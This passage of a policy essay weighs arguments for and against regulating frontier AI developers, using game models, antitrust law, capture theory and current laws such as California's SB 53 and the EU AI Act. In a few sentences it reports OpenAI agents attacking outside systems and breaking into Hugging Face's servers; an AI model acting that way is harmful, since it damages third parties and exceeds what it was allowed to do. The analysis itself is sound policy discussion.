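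Their reasons concerned the technology and would apply to any leader. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly. The authors did not think the models of 2023 yet posed a severe threat to public safety, and they warned against both overregulation and delay.

Anthropic asked for less at the time, supporting laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results but did not set standards. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and he feared that a detailed law would impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, which are much easier to revise than a law. If a company writes a fixed list of requirements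 for future models, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little may well take up 95% of the work.

By June Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed security experts, and he expected biological risks to follow. Disclosure had been meant to gather evidence for better-aimed laws later. In the game, disclosure may raise a leader's confidence in a rival, but it adds no penalty for going fast. Amodei's worry about rigid lists still applies to the binding rules he now wants, and he did not fully answer it.

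Rivalry is more prominent in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, but that caution by individual companies was no longer enough. AI was speeding up the development of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

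Amodei promised to give evaluators embedded at Anthropic desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Anthropic could do that alone, but limiting the pace of development required the other companies to take part. Amodei thought regulation would work best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage and attacks the plan as a gift to established companies.

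A day after he and Musk backed the slowdown, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis also backed the slowdown. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to make the idea "more than just talk".

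Selfish leaders would also agree, since they too prefer 8 each to 5 each, so this agreement is not proof that the leaders are public-spirited and merely need assurance. Selfish and public-spirited leaders would differ in how they behave when they think nobody is checking.

### Reputation and lawsuits as the penalty

A penalty need not come from a regulator. Customers might leave a careless company, and victims might sue it.

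In the game, lawsuits would work well if courts made fast companies pay for all the harm they caused. A lone offender would owe 6 and two offenders would owe 3 each, both more than the 2 needed to deter them. But if a company can pay no more than 3 before it goes bankrupt, and victims have only an even chance of proving who was responsible, the expected penalty falls to 1.5. Selfish leaders would then go fast, though leaders who counted half of the public harm would be careful if they saw at least a 1/6 chance that their rival would be too.

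Liability therefore seems a reasonable substitute for regulation when the harm is traceable and the company can afford to pay for it. It is poorly suited to the catastrophes that worry Amodei, as Askell and colleagues recognised. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse. Lawsuits also come after the damage, which is too late if it is irreversible.

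Reputation has a similar weakness, since customers mostly learn how safe a model is from its failures. The pressure may also fall on the wrong companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a large language model, as frontier developers usually do, and several others compete to sell products built on it. The competing sellers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit of a safer model.

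Caution may put a company at less of a disadvantage than the game implies, since Anthropic has made caution part of its brand and Karpf describes it as currently winning the race. Leaders can also evidently resist some commercial pressure. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because doing so would be "ill-advised" amid the concerns about safety. But Amodei, who had particular reason to believe that caution helps a company compete, concluded that the market alone would not slow the industry down enough.

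### Whether the companies could agree without a law

If all the companies want to slow down, perhaps they can agree to do so. In a spring 2026 essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too "in a verifiable manner". A public-spirited leader in the game takes almost exactly this position. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked every laboratory to pause for six months but offered no way to check that they had. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, and no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), who recounts both episodes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

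A verified agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. A standard example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like an agreement of that kind.

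Courts may not accept safety as an excuse either. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

The legal risk depends on how the companies design their agreement. If each decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact to pause is the riskiest form. Felstead finds it easier to defend an intermediate version, in which every company contracts separately with the same auditor, and the auditor calls a pause when a model fails its tests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, says courts would view joint safety research more favorably if each company still set its own timetable. That would avoid much of the legal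 risk, but the companies would no longer have an agreed limit on speed.

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause believable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. The companies might win such a case, but their lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

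People disagree about how large this obstacle is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can already distinguish honest safety cooperation from collusion or the agencies need to issue clearer guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Altman evidently thinks much of the work can start without one. He is probably right about shared testing standards, but a binding limit on speed is harder to defend.

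Congress could remove the obstacle by waiving the antitrust rules for agreements of this kind or by ordering every frontier developer to stop at specified levels of danger. Felstead calls such an order the cleanest solution, because companies that obey the same legal command are not conspiring, but he considers it the less likely of the two in the near term. Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers", and some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have resisted the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

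A waiver is a serious alternative to regulation. With a waiver, the two companies in the game could sign a contract with a penalty above 2, enforceable in court. But a third company could refuse to sign and gain by going fast while the others held back. The signatories would also choose the pace that suited them. In Gan's model, the coordinated pace maximises the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out customers and the losses of outsiders. An agreement between companies could therefore set a pace too fast for the public's safety, or become a cover for keeping prices high. The people who write a public rule can at least choose to take these interests into account.

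Verification is hard even with a law, because somebody still has to decide which test results trigger a pause, who judges them and when work may resume. Government can compel a reluctant company to admit inspectors, but this won't help if the inspectors don't know how to measure the danger, since they may then be too strict or too lenient.

An American statute also doesn't bind every developer in the race. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can move fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer weaker rules. Anthropic wrote in its essay that a meaningful pause would need laboratories in several countries, and that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". How much this weakens the case for a national law depends on how far behind the foreign developers are. If a rule delays American companies by less than their lead, they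 can use part of the lead for safety. If it delays them by more, the two-company game repeats between countries, and no legislature above them can set a penalty.

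## The case against regulation: governments fail too

The arguments for regulation so far compare AI companies as they are with a law that works roughly as intended. Opponents reply that such a law is unlikely, because politicians who need campaign money would write it, officials with careers to protect would enforce it, and the companies would lobby both.

The economist Harold Demsetz made this objection in general form in 1969. He complained that writers on public policy compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one, notice a gap and conclude that the existing arrangement is inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare arrangements that could exist. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his list of the fallacies it encourages. People assume that the grass is greener on the other side, expect a free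 lunch and suppose that "people could be different". Counting on either regulators or a new chief executive to be selfless is an example of the third fallacy.

Demsetz's standard applies equally to critics of regulation, who make the same mistake if they compare a real agency with an ideal world of well-informed customers and swift courts. The case against regulation therefore needs a reason to expect that agencies will fail, and public choice economists have offered one.

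### How an industry acquires regulation

A democracy can adopt rules that help a few companies and harm almost everyone else. The American economist Mancur Olson explained how in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and one person's help rarely decides the outcome, so most of them leave the work to others. Small groups escape this problem more easily, because each member has enough at stake to pay for a campaign. This gives the five companies that dominate American frontier AI an advantage in organizing over the hundreds of millions of people who bear the risks.

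George Stigler of the University of Chicago built a theory of regulation on similar reasoning. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. For example, he said the limit on oil imports cost the United States at least $5 billion a year. That was roughly $25 a person, too little for most voters to study the question, while the refiners stood to gain a fortune.

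Stigler asked why the refiners had not taken a cash subsidy instead. He estimated that $2.5 billion would have suited them just as well, at half the cost to the public. But they would have had to share the subsidy with every new refiner who claimed it. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

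Industries also use regulation against rivals in other industries. By the early 1930s, every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. These limits followed the railways' interests quite closely, though they looked like protection for the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks were little threat. For six-wheel trucks, the length of the railway hauls had a statistically significant effect, but the quality of the roads did not.

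Voters are unlikely to punish politicians for such favours. A traveller who prefers planes to trains can buy a plane ticket, but a voter chooses one representative to decide hundreds of questions, few of which are worth the trouble of studying. A representative who refuses these favours therefore makes enemies of rich industries and wins little gratitude from voters.

Economists had long denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated. Stigler thought this was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, because the commissioners depended on the railways' political support, as more virtuous commissioners would have too. His argument applies to regulators the same reasoning about incentives that supporters of regulation apply to AI executives.

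Stigler's evidence was uneven. He tested whether occupations obtained licensing laws earlier in states where they were larger and more urban, found that most of the effects were not statistically significant, and admitted that the results were "not robust". A critic in ProMarket says he overclaimed. His theory also did not easily explain rules that plainly helped customers. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, it could not explain why regulators made electric utilities charge the same rate to people next door to the grid and those 500 miles away.

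Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, offered a more general theory in 1976. In his model, a politician wants support from both the industry and its customers, and picks the price that wins the most support overall. Suppose, for example, that a product costs nothing to make and that customers buy 10 − *p* units at a price of *p*. Competition would push the price to 0, while a monopolist would charge 5 and earn 25. If the politician cuts the price from 5 to 4, the industry loses only 1, because it sells more units, and customers gain 5.5. Letting the industry keep the last bit of monopoly profit would therefore lose the politician many votes. A politician who cares three times as much about a dollar of profit as about a dollar for customers would choose a price of 4, and one who cares twice as much would choose about 3.3.

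In this model, capture gets the industry much of what it wants but never everything. If the model fits AI, a law that developers helped shape would be weaker than the public would choose, but not worthless.

A safety rule may also work as intended and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes examples that Peltzman later gave. Large drug companies can afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many small banks to close or sell.

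### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI companies

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a White House office in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would get rid of them.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the old laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers supported them because they gained a day without competition from bars.

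In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the campaigners are sincere. It says the companies might want protection because the technical lead has passed among five or six of them, about ten more are close behind, and the price of a model of given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. Legislators know much less about the technology than the companies do, so they ask the companies for help. The paper argues that the resulting safety rules also protect those companies from competitors.

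Critics have made this charge against particular executives. In 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that an agency license large AI models and test them before release. Econlib, an economics website, interpreted this as a request for barriers to entry. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency standard. The libertarian magazine Reason responded with an article titled *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, whom Reason quoted against Amodei, thought that fifty state transparency laws would be a burden but that national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go".

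The critics have shown a motive and an opportunity, but they have much less evidence that a frontier law would shut anyone out. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A start-up that builds products on another company's model would have no obligations under the bill. A company that can afford training on that scale can probably afford an audit. Delay may hurt a newcomer more than fees, especially if the examiners are busy with its larger rivals.

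Politics can also favour small companies over large ones. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Frontier AI has few firms, so AI start-ups may not benefit in the same way.

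The charge is more convincing for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model or reverse its release. Anthropic can withdraw a model from its servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that banning open models would legally protect a small group of American companies from competition. He would rather rely on the companies that sell access to models, since they can see how customers use them. That would do little about models that people run on their own computers. Stricter treatment of open models may be right if they are more dangerous, but legislators should be wary of relying on companies that sell closed models to make that judgment.

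A request for regulation can be right even if the motive behind it is selfish. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but that has no bearing on whether the laws reduced drunkenness. The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory gives legislators a reason to check who gains from the details of a bill, such as its thresholds, exemptions and deadlines, but it does not help them judge whether the danger is real.

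### When capture makes a rule not worth having

In the invented example of the good and bad leaders, capture could make a rule not worth having. With a 0.7 chance of a good leader, expected harm was 44, so a rule that prevented 40% of it saved 17.6 and was worth its cost of 10. If capture halves the rule's effect to 20%, the rule saves 8.8 and still costs 10. Capture might also shut out competitors, which the last row counts as a further cost of 5.

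| | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule works as intended | 17.6 | 10 | 7.6 |
| Capture halves its effect | 8.8 | 10 | −1.2 |
| Capture halves its effect and shuts out competitors | 8.8 | 15 | −6.2 |

Legislators have to decide before they know whether capture will happen. If the worst outcome they fear is the one in the middle row, they should adopt the rule unless they think capture is more than about 86% likely. If they fear the outcome in the last row, that threshold falls to about 55%. Someone who considers capture nearly certain, as Stigler's theory suggests, should reject the rule in both cases.

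Even then, the leaders' conduct matters. If the chance of a good leader falls below about 0.62, expected harm rises above 50, and a rule that prevents only a fifth of it prevents more than 10 units of harm. People who think very badly of the companies' leaders can accept the public choice argument and still prefer a half-captured rule to none, as long as the rule doesn't also damage competition.

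### What officials can know

Even an uncaptured regulator could still write bad rules because it lacks information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local. A manager knows which machine is idle and which supplier is late, and no central office could collect all such facts in time to use them. R Street likewise argues that AI developers and users understand their own models better than any agency does, so a single framework would fit many of those models badly.

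Officials also have reasons to prefer uniform rules, even when they fit badly. Yandle noticed that such rules are easier to enforce and leave officials fewer decisions to get wrong. American regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, though a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. They also required cars to have catalytic converters, which needed more expensive unleaded petrol. Some drivers bought leaded petrol to save money, which ruined the converters and increased pollution. An AI agency could make the same mistake by prescribing a list of tests that developers learn to pass without making their models safer.

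Hayek's argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. He thought prices bring scattered knowledge together, since a shortage in one place raises the price everywhere. But a developer cannot learn from market prices how likely its model is to help somebody build a weapon, and most of the people at risk are not its customers. Developers may not know the risks either, as OpenAI found in July when its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

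The British scholar David Collingridge described another difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People often use this dilemma to argue for caution about regulating early, but it also shows the risk of waiting too long.

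In his June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted both Hayek's point and Collingridge's, but argued that the risks are now clear enough to name. His proposal covers four: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for one of these reasons, with safeguards against political favouritism.

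Events support Amodei best on cyberattacks. He wrote only that the biological risks, and then those from AI acting by itself, might come soon. David Sacks is much more skeptical. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks told a conference in September that the idea that humanity will go extinct was a "hoax". He did not rule out a federal law, but said policymakers must ensure it "actually makes sense". Amodei has answered Hayek on cyberattacks, but on the other risks he asks legislators to act on a forecast. That may be reasonable where the first clear proof would be a disaster, but it leaves more room for error than he suggests.

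Amodei himself is critical of regulators in medicine. He wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system, partly because the agencies assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. He fears that AI-designed drugs will overwhelm these agencies. He wants a strict regulator for AI and a more flexible one for medicine, which is consistent if AI is the more dangerous of the two. But a sceptic can fairly ask what would stop an AI regulator from developing the faults he sees in the drug agencies.

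### Whether existing law is enough

Sacks also said that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools. A good deal of general law does apply to them:

- A company that lies to customers or investors about its safety tests may commit fraud.
- A company that fails to take reasonable care may owe damages for negligence.
- Sellers must pay for injuries from defective products, though courts have often doubted whether software counts as a product.
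- Customers can sue a company that breaks its contract with them.

General law avoids some of the problems of a new agency. A judge looks at what happened, so nobody has to predict which risks will matter. A law that applies to every industry is also harder for one industry to capture.

A victim like Hugging Face is in a good position to use such law because it knows whose models attacked it, it can estimate its losses, and OpenAI can afford to pay. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it was "too easy" to blame the agent and hold nobody responsible. The two companies have since worked together on security.

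Lawsuits deter catastrophes only weakly. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $5 billion, because they can lose no more than the company. A precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk would save the public $50 billion and the owners $2.5 billion in expected losses. Owners who care only about money would refuse to pay for it. Insurance would narrow the gap only up to the size of the policy.

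Some harms are also hard to trace. An attacker might use several models, or a modified copy of an open one, and a victim would have to prove which developer's carelessness caused the harm. Damages are also paid only after the harm is done, which is too late in an epidemic. A judge can order a developer to stop doing something dangerous before anyone gets hurt, but the person asking must usually show that serious harm is likely, and the developer often holds the evidence.

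Opponents of regulation who rely on existing law also have to leave it in force. In May 2025 the Alliance for the Future (2025), an advocacy group, supported the House's moratorium on state AI laws on the grounds that it would keep "technology-neutral protections". But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* claims that the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits for fraud and wrongful death. Later drafts exempted generally applicable laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

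R Street would supplement the courts with private governance, in which competing organisations set standards and certify models. It expects a certifier that does the job badly to lose its reputation and then its business, and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples. Insurers are the better example, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Rating agencies charge the companies they rate, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI certifier paid by developers would face the same temptation to be lenient, and the outsiders most at risk would not be its customers.

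### Innovation and the race with China

The Trump administration has held back from regulation mainly because of economic and military competition. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reports that the president withdrew a stricter draft of his June 2026 order on testing because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI. The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles AI bills, said in September that it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow.

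The best-known figure for the cost of regulation is $600 billion. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA estimated that the federal government would gain this much by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

Of that total, $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA took the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, and assumed that the government would collect its usual 17.3% of the extra output each year. By crediting the whole amount to overriding the state laws, CCIA also assumed that AI would add nothing to the economy if those laws stayed. If the laws reduced AI's benefit by a tenth, the lost revenue would be about $56 billion.

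The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumed that a single set of rules would raise AI use among federal contractors by 20%, and that this would make them 3% more productive. In a separate calculation, CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, put the total gain at up to $269 billion, so the result evidently depends heavily on the assumptions.

The estimate is also poor evidence against a single federal law for frontier developers. It covers every state law on AI, including rules for businesses that only use it, and frontier rules are a small part of these. CCIA's complaint is that state laws conflict, and a single federal law would partly fix that.

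A more serious argument comes from Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but doubts that they can control the development of ever more capable systems. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, so inspectors would find it harder to identify than a uranium plant. Law-abiding countries would keep an agreement while others secretly broke it, and a company that disliked American rules could move abroad or publish its model. He calls a rule that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication".

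He probably exaggerates how easy it is to hide. A bedroom may be enough for adapting a published model, but developers train frontier models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and use enormous amounts of electricity. Moving abroad would also be slow and expensive for these companies. But his point about foreign rivals does not depend on their being able to hide, since American law does not apply to them even when everyone knows where they are.

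In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that sacrificing safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the winner's lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer despite the new dangers.

On the first, he cites a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American companies had about ten times as much computing infrastructure and far more private investment. Newer evidence supports the same point. Stout reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even sceptics rated about equal to the best public models from early that year. The White House accused Moonshot of training it on an Anthropic model's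 answers. If that is true, a lead is hard to keep partly because rivals can copy the leader.

A short lead makes victory worth less, as Abiri says. But it also leaves American developers less time to spend on safety before a rival catches up, which strengthens Koonin's warning about rules that bind only one side.

The case against regulation depends a lot on how much the rules slow developers down. Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often encourages innovation, because companies and investors like to know what the rules are. Most of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is mildly reassuring, but a factory that fits a filter can keep running, while an AI developer that must wait for approval cannot release its model. Disclosure rules seem likely to cause little delay, but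 a licensing requirement could cause a lot.

China's experience also weakens the claim that regulation makes a country fall behind in AI. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up anyway. Abiri's account of the Chinese rules gives less support to strict laws. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help its industry, but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

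Abiri's last condition is the hardest to assess. He argues that a country gains no security from being first to build a system that it cannot control, or one that helps small groups make biological weapons. This argument is convincing if the danger comes from the technology itself, but less so if the main danger is what a hostile government would do with a controllable system. Koonin and Abiri disagree mostly about how to weigh these two dangers.

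Koonin opposes requiring approval before release, but he still supports some regulation. He would require American frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. That body could also require a company to fix a problem before it became a public crisis.

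## The case for limited rules: disclosure, audits and emergency powers

Many people who distrust both the companies and governments want something like Koonin's proposal. They want government to know what the developers are doing and to be able to step in during an emergency, but not to approve every model.

Limited rules lose less if they go wrong. In the invented example of good and bad leaders, expected harm was 44. Suppose that legislators could choose between the strong rule in that example and a limited one that costs 2 and prevents 10% of the harm, and that capture would halve the effect of either. The net gains are:

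| | Works as intended | Capture halves its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rule | 7.6 | −1.2 |
| Limited rule | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The limited rule is worth having even if it is captured, but the strong rule does so much more when it works that it is the better choice unless the chance of capture exceeds about 79%. If capturing the strong rule would also shut out competitors, with the same loss of 5 as before, that threshold falls to about 45%. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to prefer limited rules only for people who think capture is fairly likely. Supporters of limited rules usually also argue that disclosure and audits produce the information legislators would need to write a stronger rule properly.

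### Building the power before using it

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, develops this second reason. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years, and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody yet knows how best to govern AI, but they think governments will eventually have to, and building competent institutions takes years. They therefore argue that governments should start preparing now, before deciding how much to regulate.

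They reject leaving AI to the market, because competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety. They also reject the precautionary principle, which calls for decisive action against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. They object mainly that it gives little guidance about what to regulate, since it applies when nobody understands the risks.

Their own programme includes:

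- reporting requirements for frontier developers;
- protected channels through which employees can warn the government;
- information-sharing between allied governments;
- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute;
- government capacity to test models before release;
- security standards for model weights.

They expect all this to cost taxpayers some money and the companies almost nothing.

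A government with its own testers and its own sources inside the companies would depend less on what the companies choose to tell it. That would help with the form of capture R Street described, in which legislators know too little and ask the industry for help. It would do less about political pressure, because a company that can lobby against a strict rule today can lobby later against any use of the new powers. *Radical Optionality* does not name the evidence that should trigger those powers. Flexible definitions can keep up with the technology, but they also give officials more decisions for lobbyists to influence.

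### Inspectors licensed by government and paid by companies

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that government should regulate AI through private intermediaries. Government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while government checked their results and revoked the licences of those that failed.

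This answers some of Hayek's objection, because a private regulator can pay for scarce experts and change its methods faster than an agency can change its rules. It may also limit capture, since the government still checks the results even if a developer wins over its own regulator. But rare catastrophes are hard to use as a measure of performance, because a bad regulator might go years without an accident.

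In 2025, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, proposed that private bodies authorised by government certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The scheme keeps officials away from the models, which should reassure people who fear government more than the companies. Its weak point is the protection from lawsuits, because a lenient certifier would miss dangers and also spare developers a legal penalty. Ball has also suggested a federal transparency duty for the largest developers.

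In both schemes the developer chooses and pays its inspector. Suppose an inspector earns 10 a year from a developer, expects the contract to last five more years, and sees a 30% chance that a critical report would end it. An honest report has an expected cost to the inspector of 0.3 × 50 = 15. If the inspector would lose a licence worth 100 for being caught, leniency is more profitable unless the government has more than a 15% chance of discovering it. The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients, and an inspector that loses one of two large developers loses half its business.

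In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is unclear which mattered most. Pollution is also far easier to measure than whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon.

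Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market for AI in 2023 and found that paying private regulators with public money could backfire if they were rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their behaviour to the regulators' effort, which would leave regulators little reason to develop better tests. Bova and his colleagues recommend rewarding regulators unless they miss something they should have caught.

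### The rules in force

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its duties don't begin until January 1, 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
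|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
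| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California law requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

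Illinois lawmakers passed a third measure, SB 315, in May 2026 to make the largest models more transparent and their developers more accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic supported all three measures.

The European law goes further. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models above the higher threshold must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53. The European fines are also much larger. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

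A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the law, but has to show that it complies another way.

All these laws use computing power in training to decide which models need the most attention, but this measure is becoming less reliable. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can gain abilities after training if it uses more computing power on each answer, or if a developer connects it to tools and lets it act as an agent. In his illustration, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by working longer on each problem. The first model would escape the extra duties in both Europe and California. Ansari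 would keep the thresholds as a first filter and add oversight of how people run the models.

### What the laws have achieved so far

There can't yet be evidence about compliance with New York's law because its duties have not started. California's law has applied to developers for only eleven months, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four. These periods are too short to judge how well either regime works, especially at preventing rare disasters.

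In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required them only when such a model could also work by itself for long periods. Before SB 53, a dispute over the wording of a company's policy had no legal consequences. Now it may, but a developer can still protect itself by writing a vaguer policy.

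In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, giving the state one document and keeping another "for real". Anthropic may have innocent reasons for separating its legal duties from its more ambitious goals, since its stricter promises might otherwise become legally binding. But at least on paper, this is the minimal compliance that Frey's theory predicts.

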